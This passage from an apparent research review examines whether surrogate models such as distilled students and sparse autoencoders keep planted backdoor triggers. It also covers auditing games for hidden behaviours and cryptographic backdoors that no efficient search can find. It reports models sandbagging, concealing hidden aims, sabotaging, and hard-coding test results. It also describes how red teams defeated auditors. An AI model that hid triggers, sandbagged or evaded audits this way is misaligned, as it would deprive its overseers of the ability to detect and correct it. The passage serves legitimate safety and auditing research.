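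To test how the student learns the trigger, Fu and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in the cue and gave the student the same averaged teacher probabilities for both. The gap between the student's triggered and clean behaviour nearly vanished. This is good evidence that on-policy students learn the trigger from the difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without the cue. Without the trigger, students trained on answers gave harmful responses to 6.7% of the test prompts and on-policy students to 15.8%. Fu and colleagues do not report how often the students agree with the teacher.

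The inspectors cannot rely on such exposure. A cue in 2% of prompts is two million times as common as the one in the running example, which has only a 0.003% chance of appearing in 3,000 prompts drawn from 𝒟. If the inspectors suspect particular cues, they can add them to the distillation prompts, but it would be simpler to try those cues on f.

Fu and colleagues also developed a defence that rewrites unusual words in each prompt and discards the teacher's original probabilities wherever the rewriting changes them too much. It cut the student's rate of harmful responses to triggered prompts from 89.2% to 15.0%. This would help a company that wants to deploy the student, but inspectors who used the defence while trying to learn about f would be removing the behaviour they are looking for.

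### Triggers in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from teacher to student through data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer requires both models to share a base model, and it depends mostly on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

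Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a trigger can pass this way. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for about 90,000 lists of numbers, which contained no names or French. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names and the students on 23.5%, with the three students ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. Neither the teachers nor the students answered in French on prompts with male names or no names.

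Written answers alone also passed on the trigger, but much less efficiently. One student trained on 4.5 million lists gave no French answers to prompts with female names until it had processed about 3.4 million lists. Its rate then reached 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues' students had 3,000, so their near-zero result for answers may partly reflect the small amount of data, though the comparison is loose because the models, triggers and training methods all differed. Dubiński and colleagues found that the rate of French answers never exceeded 1% when they changed which parts of the network they trained.

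Subliminal learning requires a shared base model, which limits how much it could help the inspectors. In a test with a different trait, skill at counting letters, a student from another model family gained nothing from its teacher's answers. A student small enough to inspect easily will often have a different base model from f, so training it on number lists would probably not give it the trigger.

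### A triggered student of a clean teacher

A student can also have a trigger that its teacher lacks. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) left the teacher clean and tampered only with the distillation images. They altered pictures of deer so that the teacher classified them as frogs, and added a small white square to each. The student learned to associate the square with frogs.

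When shown otherwise unaltered pictures of deer with the square added, students trained on the most effective alterations answered "frog" at least 99% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for students distilled from clean images. Altering only a tenth of the deer pictures, or about 1% of the training images, still gave a rate of about 75%. With the most effective alterations, accuracy on clean images was 75% to 82%, no worse than the 74% to 77% without tampering. Some weaker alterations barely worked, and in one experiment on larger photographs, accuracy on clean images fell from 77% to 51%.

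Ma and colleagues say that the teacher ignores the square on ordinary images, but they do not tabulate its responses or report how often teacher and student agree on clean images. Still, the experiment gives inspectors a reason to control where their distillation data comes from. If they collect prompts from the web, an attacker could plant a trigger in the surrogate without changing f, and the inspectors might attribute the trigger to f.

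### From the student back to the teacher

If the inspectors find a trigger in a student, they should add the same cue to prompts for f. Most of the strongly triggered teachers in these experiments responded to their cue nearly every time, so a few prompts would usually be enough to confirm a similar trigger. If f behaves normally on 300 randomly drawn prompts with the cue added, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on at most 1% of such prompts. The student's trigger then probably came from the distillation data or from the student's own earlier training, though f could have a related trigger with a different cue.

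A clean student gives much weaker evidence. Suppose that ten of 100 networks contain triggers, and that the inspectors distil each network into a student. If no trigger passes to a student, all 100 students are clean, and the chance that a clean student's teacher has a trigger is still 10%. If half of the triggers pass and the inspectors recognise all of those, 95 students look clean and five of them have teachers with triggers, so the chance falls only to 5.3%. Students trained on answers to ordinary prompts are the most likely to be clean, so they are the least informative about f.

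Even the second figure is optimistic, because the researchers in all of these experiments knew the cue and entered it themselves, while inspectors would have to discover it. A distilled language model is usually no more readable than its teacher, and an inherited trigger often works less reliably than the original. In the smaller Qwen student, the best-transferring trigger worked 19% of the time, so an inspector who happened to type the right cue once would still have had an 81% chance of getting an ordinary answer.

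## Do sparse replacement models preserve planted triggers?

A distilled student has to learn everything from its teacher's outputs, and many students in the experiments above never learned the trigger. A replacement model has an advantage because it keeps the original attention layers. But the trigger's effect may also depend on the substituted parts, which are trained only to minimise an average error.

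### Global and local replacement models

The simplest case is a sparse autoencoder at one layer. Let h(x) be the activation at that layer on prompt x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that f(x) = F(h(x)). The autoencoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ(x), with an error e(x) = h(x) − ĥ(x). If the network continues from the rebuilt activation alone, the surrogate is

$$g(x) = F\big(\hat h(x)\big).$$

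This is a global surrogate, which runs on any prompt and makes whatever errors it makes. It keeps a trigger only if ĥ(x) keeps the part of h(x) that leads F to the triggered output. A local surrogate for one prompt x₀ adds back the error recorded on that prompt:

$$g_{x_0}(x) = F\big(\hat h(x) + e(x_0)\big).$$

At x = x₀ the sum equals h(x₀), so the outputs match by construction. They would match even if the autoencoder always returned zero, because the error would then be the whole activation. On any other prompt, the activation is wrong by e(x₀) − e(x), which can be large.

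The local models of Ameisen and colleagues also reuse the prompt's attention patterns, so one built on a clean prompt has no recorded errors or attention patterns for a trigger's extra tokens. An exact match on a million clean prompts would provide no evidence about a triggered one. The inspectors could build a new local model for each prompt, but they would have to run f on that prompt first, and the new model would only reproduce the output they had already seen.

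The 50% agreement reported earlier comes from the global model. Ameisen and colleagues drew prompts at random and kept those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This leaves out the easy tokens, so agreement over all text is probably higher. The selection also excludes every token the original got wrong, so the figure doesn't show whether the replacement model repeats the original's mistakes.

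Part of the disagreement comes from errors that build up with depth. Each transcoder feature was trained on the original network's activations, but in the global model it receives activations that earlier replacements have altered. Errors also grow with depth in local models. When the researchers changed an activation in both the local model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over the following layers, and the size of the effect in the local model could end up badly wrong.

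Draye and colleagues give newer figures for two small language models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Their transcoders explain about 70% to 80% of the variance. Their attribution graphs, which trace how features influence the output on one prompt, have a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. Reconstruction errors appear in these graphs as error nodes, whose effects are included but not explained. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. Completeness is a similar measure that gives partial credit for influence that is partly explained. A graph can have a replacement score of 0.8 even when its local model matches the original exactly, so these scores can't be compared with the 50%.

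High average scores can also hide a failure on an unusual prompt. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user writes a request for malware in scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, and the graph cannot show why the model refuses. They find this unsurprising because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text, which is also true of many trigger strings.

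In image models, the result also depends on where the replacement happens. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, report that transcoders could replace MLPs without lowering classification accuracy mainly in later layers, or when they replaced the MLP outputs only for the token that summarises the image. This accuracy is again an average over ordinary images.

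A replacement model can match a network's outputs and still misrepresent how the network computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network with a known multi-step computation, which a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite as a sum of one-step shortcuts without changing the behaviour. The usual penalties for using many features can encourage this rewrite. For the inspectors, this error matters less than a lost trigger, since a replacement model that leaks the password through the wrong mechanism still reveals the leak.

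### How one trigger works inside a network

Three studies from 2026 examine the same triggers in Gaperon, a family of English–French language models. Gaperon's developers planted the triggers during pre-training and designed them to be harmless. When an English prompt ends with a particular sequence of three Latin words, the model continues in French. Another three-word sequence makes it continue in German.

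Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, searched models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters for the attention heads involved in the response to a trigger. They ran each model on prompts with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They compared the ten heads with the largest effect to the ten that matter most when a prompt without a trigger is written in French or German. Depending on the model and language, the two sets shared three to six heads, whereas two random sets would share almost none.

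The trigger seems to work largely by switching on parts that the network already uses for language. Disabling the shared heads worsened the models' predictions of German text but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they saw so much French in training that they produce it by default.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine information from the trigger's nine tokens in the activation at the last position of the prompt. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers, and the MLP in the last layer turns it into French words. Copying that MLP's output from a triggered run into a run without a working trigger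 recovers about 62% of the shift towards French.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each layer to label the activations French or English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, they labelled the activations English through most of the middle and later layers, and French only at the end. The trigger's signal was still present at every layer, because replacing the activation at the last position with one from a run without the trigger, at any layer, removed almost the whole effect.

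A probe fitted to ordinary French and English is a small surrogate, and it failed on triggered prompts although it was accurate on ordinary ones. Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English, but their check of this was inconclusive because that direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden. The experiments that replaced activations are stronger evidence, but they show only that the signal is present and that these probes miss it.

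### What reconstruction does to the trigger

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models and then inserted them into the models during text generation. They used three kinds of training text, with triggered examples making up about 0.02% of the first, 1% of the second and none of the third. Each autoencoder reconstructed the output of an attention layer, the output of an MLP, or the residual stream, which is the running total to which every attention layer and MLP adds its output.

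The trigger-free text is closest to the inspectors' situation. Even a frequency of 0.02% is 20,000 times that of the cue in the running example, which occurs in one in 100 million prompts. The autoencoders were trained on four billion tokens, equivalent to about four million prompts of 1,000 tokens each. A sample of that size would have only a 4% chance of containing the cue.

At layer 15 of the larger model, some autoencoders trained without the trigger learned features that could switch the output language. Adding one to the residual stream switched 91% of clean English prompts to French, and adding another switched 93% to German. But when the same autoencoders rebuilt the residual stream on triggered prompts, with no feature removed, the model switched to French on only 16% of prompts and to German on none. In the unmodified models, the triggers work up to 99% of the time. Each figure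 comes from 100 prompts, so the true rates on triggered prompts could be roughly 10% to 24% for French and up to 3% for German. The surrogate had a feature for French, but the Latin words mostly no longer activated it.

Antoun and colleagues excluded these runs from a later test of how far the switch rate falls when they remove particular features. They counted a run as valid only if reconstruction alone left the rate at 50% or more. This rule is sensible for their test, because they could not measure the removal of a behaviour that had already gone. But the excluded runs are the most informative for anyone who wants to use the reconstruction as a surrogate.

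Other reconstructions kept the trigger. At layer 26, two of the valid runs without triggered training text still switched on 75% of prompts for French and 92% for German. A reconstruction can therefore preserve a trigger even when its training text contains no triggers. These runs don't measure how often that happens, because they were selected for having the largest effect when features were removed, from among the runs that had passed the 50% rule.

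Training an autoencoder on triggered examples did not guarantee that it would preserve the trigger. The next table covers four autoencoders for the residual stream at layer 15, all trained on the text with 1% triggered examples. F1 measures how well the best single feature separates triggered prompts from other text, with 1 meaning perfect separation.

| Features in the autoencoder | Sparsity setting | F1, French / German | Still switch to French | Still switch to German |
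|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 82% | 92% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0% | 11% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 89% | 92% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0% | 33% |

In the second and fourth rows, a feature identifies every triggered prompt, yet the rebuilt activation rarely or never produces the switch. Whether the surrogate kept the behaviour depended on a training setting unrelated to the trigger, and the F1 scores did not reflect the difference.

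### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

A feature can fire on every triggered prompt without contributing to the trigger's effect, so Antoun and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they removed up to ten features that fire on triggered prompts and counted how many prompts still switched. In the second, they added a single feature to clean prompts and counted how many switched without the trigger. The table gives the best results for each site at layer 15, again with 1% triggered text, and its columns can come from different autoencoders.

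| Site and language | Best F1 | Fall in triggered switches after removal | Clean prompts switched by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, French | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| MLP, French | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| Residual stream, French | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% |
| Attention, German | 1.00 | 1 point | 0% |
| MLP, German | 1.00 | 4 points | 0% |
| Residual stream, German | 1.00 | 92 points | 0% |

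All three sites contain perfect detectors, but only features in the residual stream control the behaviour. This fits the path that Kulumba and colleagues traced, in which no MLP in the middle layers contributes constructively to the signal. Removing features stopped the switch to German, but no single feature could start it. German makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text, so producing it may take a stronger intervention than one feature provides.

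In the smaller model too, a layer where adding a feature caused the language switch was not always one where removing features prevented it. With 0.02% triggered text, adding one feature at layer 8 switched 98% of clean prompts to French, while removing features at that layer cut the triggered switches by at most five percentage points. At layer 12, the opposite held for German. Removing features cut the switches by 86 points, while adding them never switched more than 4% of prompts.

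A local model can mislead, as the last layer of the larger model shows. Antoun and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to French output, and they added the reconstruction error back so that the model's output stayed the same. Three features that fire on triggered prompts ranked among the top 20 contributors on most prompts. But adding any of them to clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing all three raised the rate of French on triggered prompts from 71% to 77%. The switch to French is already determined by that layer, and the features only reflect it.

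The inspectors need a surrogate that both keeps the trigger and makes it visible, and a single autoencoder may do only one. In the layer-26 run that kept 75% of the French switches, no feature came close to identifying the trigger (the best F1 for French at that layer was 0.17), so someone reading through the features would have had little chance of noticing it. The autoencoders in the second and fourth rows of the first table have the opposite problem. They contain a perfect detector for the trigger, but the surrogate behaves almost as if there were no trigger.

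Even a feature that detects the cue perfectly is hard to recognise for someone who doesn't know the cue. People usually work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it most strongly. Draye and colleagues' software collects these texts from a sample of, for example, ten million tokens. At 1,000 tokens per prompt, that sample has about a 0.01% chance of containing the inspectors' cue, so a feature that fires only on the cue would appear to do nothing. Antoun and colleagues did not have this problem because they used triggered prompts to select features, even for the autoencoders trained on data without triggers.

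The autoencoder itself can also cause a dangerous behaviour. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) found that a tampered autoencoder can score almost normally on several standard quality measures.

### From one site to a full replacement model

All of these reconstructions replaced a single activation at a single layer, while a global replacement model replaces every MLP at once. Error accumulates with each replacement, which suggests that a trigger is less likely to survive. However, a replacement model leaves the residual stream in place, and the severe losses came from rebuilding the residual stream. When Antoun and colleagues rebuilt only the MLP output at layer 15, at least 91% of triggered prompts still switched to French. That result is weak evidence about the last layer, whose MLP is mostly responsible for producing French.

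A replacement model of Gaperon would keep the attention heads that assemble the signal, although the replaced MLPs in the early layers would alter their inputs. Its transcoder would then have to reproduce what the last MLP does. Kulumba and colleagues found that this MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French similarly, so features learned from ordinary French might also respond to the signal. But they might ignore it, as the language probes did, and the published results are compatible with either outcome.

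The trigger's effect is another reason for caution, because writing French is common and permitted behaviour in these models and the trigger only has to make them switch to it. A trigger for harmful answers may have to overcome safety training, and the distilled students already gave different results for refusals and harmful compliance. Antoun and colleagues expect other triggers to have separate features that detect, carry and express them, but not necessarily at the same layers and positions. A trigger in a deployed system could be easier or harder to reconstruct than a language switch.

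The evidence that reconstruction loses the trigger is also incomplete. If the rebuilt activation damages the model's French in general, the switch to French would disappear even if the autoencoder had kept the trigger's signal. One could check this by giving the same reconstructed model an ordinary French text and seeing whether it continues in French. Antoun and colleagues report neither this test nor how often the reconstructed model agrees with the original on clean prompts. Without those results, we can't tell whether a surrogate with a high fidelity score lost the trigger or a poor surrogate lost many things, including the trigger.

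To fill these gaps, an experiment would have to run the original model and the global replacement model, without error terms, on the same triggered and clean prompts and let both write whole answers. It would report how often each shows the planted behaviour, how often they agree on clean prompts, and whether the replacement model can still produce the behaviour when a user openly asks for it. It would also include transcoders trained without the trigger, and report every run, not just the best ones. A separate team that did not know the trigger would then need to search the replacement model for it.

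The experiment would also need many triggers. Ten thousand prompts containing the same Latin words give a precise measurement for one trigger, but that is a sample of only one from the triggers somebody might plant. To show with 95% confidence that replacement models keep at least 95% of triggers of a given kind, researchers would have to draw 59 of them at random and find that the models keep every one. An attacker who expected this kind of inspection could still design a trigger that the models lose.

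None of the experiments described above tests a planted trigger in a full replacement model, though the single-site tests by Antoun and colleagues come closest. A first attempt on a small model should not require a prohibitive amount of compute. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 processors, and the smallest Gaperon model is about the same size as that Llama model. Larger models may be harder, since Antoun and colleagues could not reliably train their autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model.

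## Why is finding a danger easier than ruling one out?

Suppose the inspectors use a surrogate g only to suggest prompts that might make f leak the password, and then run each suggestion on f. If one prompt produces the password, f's own output shows that f is dangerous, however poorly g imitates f. If none does, the inspectors have lost only computing time, and at 100 prompts a second, testing 1,000 wrong suggestions takes ten seconds. Even if only one suggestion in 1,000 were right, the inspectors would find the trigger about 100,000 times as fast as with random prompts, of which one in 100 million contains the cue.

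The claim that C contains no dangerous input is much harder to check. The inspectors can't run f on every prompt in C, so they have to trust g on the rest. Their conclusion is wrong if g lost the trigger, as many distilled students and some sparse reconstructions did, or if g kept the trigger but their search missed it.

Confirming a lead can take more than one run. If f leaks the password on only 20% of runs with the right prompt, the inspectors need 21 runs for a 99% chance of seeing it. Some harms, such as a slight preference for one country's interests, appear only as a pattern over many answers, so confirming them requires a statistical test on f.

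### A suspicious mechanism with no known trigger

The inspectors might find a feature that makes f leak the password when added to the activations of ordinary prompts, although no text they try activates it. This doesn't show that a trigger exists. Some of Antoun and colleagues' autoencoders, trained without any triggered text, had a feature that switched the output to French on most clean prompts, and any bilingual model probably has something similar. Likewise, a model that knows a password needs some internal way to produce it, even if it only writes it for an authorised administrator.

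An input in C that activates the feature would settle the question, and so would a proof that no such input exists. The proof would only have to bound one feature, but it would have to cover every prompt in C, and it would not rule out other ways the same leak could happen.

If someone may have planted a mechanism in a network, failing to activate it is weak evidence that it is harmless. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, lists a 2024 backdoor design for language models that is meant to prevent even people who have the weights from finding an input that triggers it.

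Operators can act before anyone resolves the question. They can monitor the feature while f runs and block any answer that activates it. If a leak would cost $10 million and monitoring costs $50,000, it pays for itself once the chance of a leak exceeds 0.5%, provided the alarm works. They could also remove the mechanism from f, but removing features did not always stop the language switch in Antoun and colleagues' tests.

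### What an empty search is worth

*Detection power*, written w, is the probability that a search finds a dangerous behaviour that is present. Let π be the probability, before the search, that f has such a behaviour. If the inspectors confirm every lead on f, they raise no false alarms, and after an empty search

$$\Pr[\text{danger} \mid \text{nothing found}] \;=\; \frac{\pi(1-w)}{\pi(1-w) + (1-\pi)} .$$

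With a prior of 10% and a power of 80%, the probability that a network is dangerous after the search finds nothing is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. This is a useful reduction, by a factor of more than four, but roughly one in 46 such networks would still be dangerous.

The power is itself an estimate. If the test found 16 of 20 planted dangers, the usual two-sided 95% interval for its true power runs from about 56% to 94%. The remaining probability of danger is about 4.7% at the lower end and about 0.6% at the upper end. The prior matters at least as much, and nobody has a good way to measure it. With a prior of 50% and a power of 80%, the remaining probability is 17%.

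Showing that a danger is very unlikely takes far more planted tests than anyone has run. If a search that finds nothing is to lower the probability of a danger from 10% to one in a million, it can miss only about nine dangers in a million. By the binomial limits described earlier, confirming that miss rate with 95% confidence would take about 330,000 planted tests with no misses.

Repeating the search helps only if the repeats miss different dangers. Three independent searches with 80% power that find nothing would leave about a 0.09% probability of danger. But if the method finds the same 80% of dangers every time and always misses the other 20%, the second and third searches add nothing and the probability stays at 2.2%.

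### Auditing games

Researchers measure how well they can detect hidden behaviours with *auditing games*, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. In a 2025 game organised by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model's hidden aim was to get high scores from the program that rated its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered this aim.

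People can't play the same game twice, because after the first time they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes AI agents that can replay it as often as needed. A single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden aim 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic says that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. It also warns that it developed and tested the agents on the same game.

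Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model, found seven of ten planted behaviours. The 95% interval for its detection rate is 35% to 93%, and a person still had to read the transcripts the agent picked out.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, because the group planting the behaviour was trying to win. The behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The red team of three or four people trained five models, some sandbaggers and some harmless decoys. To win outright under the rules in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the blue team had to be at least 90% sure that each sandbagger was sandbagging, no more than 50% sure that any decoy was, and able to support each accusation with understandable evidence.

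The red team won. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the blue team correctly classified one of the five models using questioning and simple classifiers trained on activations, and two after it was allowed to fine-tune the models. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained its models to imitate weaker ones so closely that they gave no obvious hints. The activation classifiers did better until the red team added distracting habits to its models, such as using double negatives or switching languages, which set off false alarms and made the blue team distrust the classifiers.

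Auditors have done better against models that don't try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. With only three saboteurs tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 29%.

### What interpretability adds to questioning

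AuditBench is the largest of these experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. For each version, they planted the behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

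With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additions also worked by prompting the model, but they used a helper model to write many varied prompts. The last column in the table applies the formula for a search that finds nothing, with a prior of 10%.

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate | Remaining probability of a hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
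| Chat, and helper-written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% | 5.1% |
| Chat, and helper-written prompts that make the model write the user's turn | 53.2% | 4.9% |
| Chat, and helper-written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Chat, and activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% | 7.9% |

These remaining probabilities are optimistic. The agent always makes ten guesses, so it never reports that it found nothing. The last column assumes that someone tests all ten guesses on the model and recognises a correct one.

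Interpretability tools helped only with the easiest models, which were trained on invented documents and given the weaker training against confession. For these models, the five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The rate stayed at about 34% for models trained on example conversations and given the same training against confession. For models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. These averages include the honesty tool, which did harm overall because it made models admit to faults they didn't have.

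Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder raised the count to 8 by giving the agent a readable feature that pointed to AI policy, but two of the helper-written prompting tools raised it to 15.

Another model cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent responded by asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and suggest that more capable agents may narrow it.

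*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found a similar ranking of methods in models trained to keep a secret. Interpretability tools did better than an auditor who saw only the model's inputs and outputs, but worse than the best prompting attacks. A model may not need to represent the secret while it refuses a direct question, so its activations often don't contain the secret.

Neither result shows that interpretability is useless where questioning fails. *Pando* (2026) points out that if prompting alone can recover the hidden information, a test can't show what interpretability tools add. It therefore gives models a known decision tree to follow, varies whether they learn to explain their choices truthfully, and scores each tool by how much it improves predictions of new behaviour compared with questioning alone.

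### Why planted tests may be too easy

All of these rates come from behaviours that researchers planted, usually by training a finished model on a small amount of unusual data. This can leave traces that a naturally arising behaviour would lack. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that asking a model whether it has any "surprising beliefs" is an effective way to expose a planted fact, because the invented training documents had described the fact as surprising. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* found that one of the models trained for the study had activation patterns biased towards its secret, which made the internal tools unrealistically effective.

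Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the planting method matters. They gave two small language models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk appeared about equally often. Then they tried to find the quirks with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

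The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly and 16.3% of the time in students distilled from them. They identified it only 10.8% of the time under the most realistic method, which put the quirk into the base model's original training data. If these rates were detection powers, a search that found nothing would lower a 10% prior to 6.1% for the directly trained models but only to 9.0% for the most realistic ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that odd-sounding training data leaves a signature, which students don't acquire because they learn from their teacher's ordinary-sounding answers.

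Diluting the odd data is not enough on its own to make planted tests realistic. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the oracles' success fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The best results also required comparing the model with a version from before it had the quirk, and the inspectors have no such version of f.

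Researchers can also make a tool look more powerful through their choice of tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that its method worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. These were selected from 13 because they showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to elicit it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. This filter, which the researchers registered in advance, is reasonable for checking whether the method works at all, but it excludes the faint behaviours that an audit is most likely to miss. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes a better filter, which checks whether a classifier can distinguish the ordinary reasoning of the model with the planted behaviour from that of the original model, and whether differences in activations reveal the behaviour.

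Some dangers could instead be easier to detect when they arise naturally than when they are planted. The AI Security Institute's models underperformed automatically on certain inputs, whereas a model that sandbagged on its own initiative would probably have to reason about when to do so, and that reasoning might be easier to detect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The 56% in the earlier example is therefore a lower limit only for dangers like the 20 planted ones, and power against other dangers could be higher or lower.

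A model may also behave differently because an audit doesn't look like real use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) scored how hard it is to tell automated audit conversations from real ones. The average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code to work with. The models cheated about as often in both cases, so the audit's artificial look probably wasn't making these models behave better. But a dangerous behavior triggered by some detail of real use could fail to appear in thousands of unrealistic conversations.

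### Can interpretability support assurance?

The argument for using interpretability in assurance starts from the fact that a model can pass any number of behavioural tests and still misbehave outside them. Barez and colleagues argue that standard safety training and adversarial testing are not robust to this kind of failure. Studying the model's features or mechanisms might show what it would do on inputs nobody has tried. The sandbagging game partly supports this view, since the transcripts did not reveal the sandbagging but the activations held some signal of it.

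Treutlein and colleagues say their results suggest that Anthropic's audit would notice if current Claude models were overtly trying to sabotage the company. This reassurance covers only overt sabotage, because they did not train their saboteurs to hide.

Szablewski and colleagues say their results cast "substantial doubt" on today's planted models as a test of interpretability. They found that several methods struggled even with a clean version of the model for comparison. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, think it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks.

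Much of this disagreement is about what the tools are for. An agent that finds a hidden aim 13% of the time is useful for producing leads, because people can run it repeatedly and check each lead on f. It is less useful for assurance, because it misses the aim in the other 87% of runs. To conclude anything from a run that finds nothing, inspectors need to know how often the tool misses dangers like the ones f might have, and current evidence suggests that this depends on the training method, the base model and the behaviour. Interpretability tools can therefore already strengthen a search for dangers, but they don't yet justify putting much weight on a search that finds none.

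### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Cryptography limits what any search can achieve against a skilled attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. The client may search with any efficient algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

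Their theorem about queries applies to any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, as cryptographers generally assume, the company can plant a backdoor that nobody without the key can feasibly find by running the classifier. Even a client who could query both the clean and the altered version would not find an input on which they differ. A surrogate fitted to such queries could match the altered classifier on every test, and the tests would give the same results if there were no backdoor.

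Access to a model's weights isn't always enough to rule out a backdoor. For two simple training methods, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that a problem related to lattices has no efficient solution, and the proof for ReLU networks assumes the same about a problem of finding hidden structure in random data.

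For networks covered by the theorem about weights, any efficient test, including one that builds a surrogate and has software inspect it, must flag clean and backdoored models almost equally often. If a test passes 95% of clean models, it also passes practically 95% of backdoored ones, so a 10% prior probability of a backdoor stays practically the same after the test. A correct verifier never certifies that small input changes can't flip a backdoored model's answers, because they can. If it often certified clean models from the same training method, its verdicts would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore almost always fail to certify the clean models too.

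*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any training method, provided that the developer scrambles the finished network before releasing it. The paper assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that the strong form of program scrambling mentioned earlier is possible. It also extends the attack to language models, but this further assumes that someone can hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

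Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and inspectors can refuse a scrambled network. The theorems apply only when an attacker deliberately plants the backdoor. They give no reason to think that dangers arising from ordinary training are impossible to find, and a search may still find cruder backdoors. But if the inspectors don't trust the supplier of f, they can't assume that more computing power or better interpretability tools will always be enough.

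### Removing a backdoor or learning its rule

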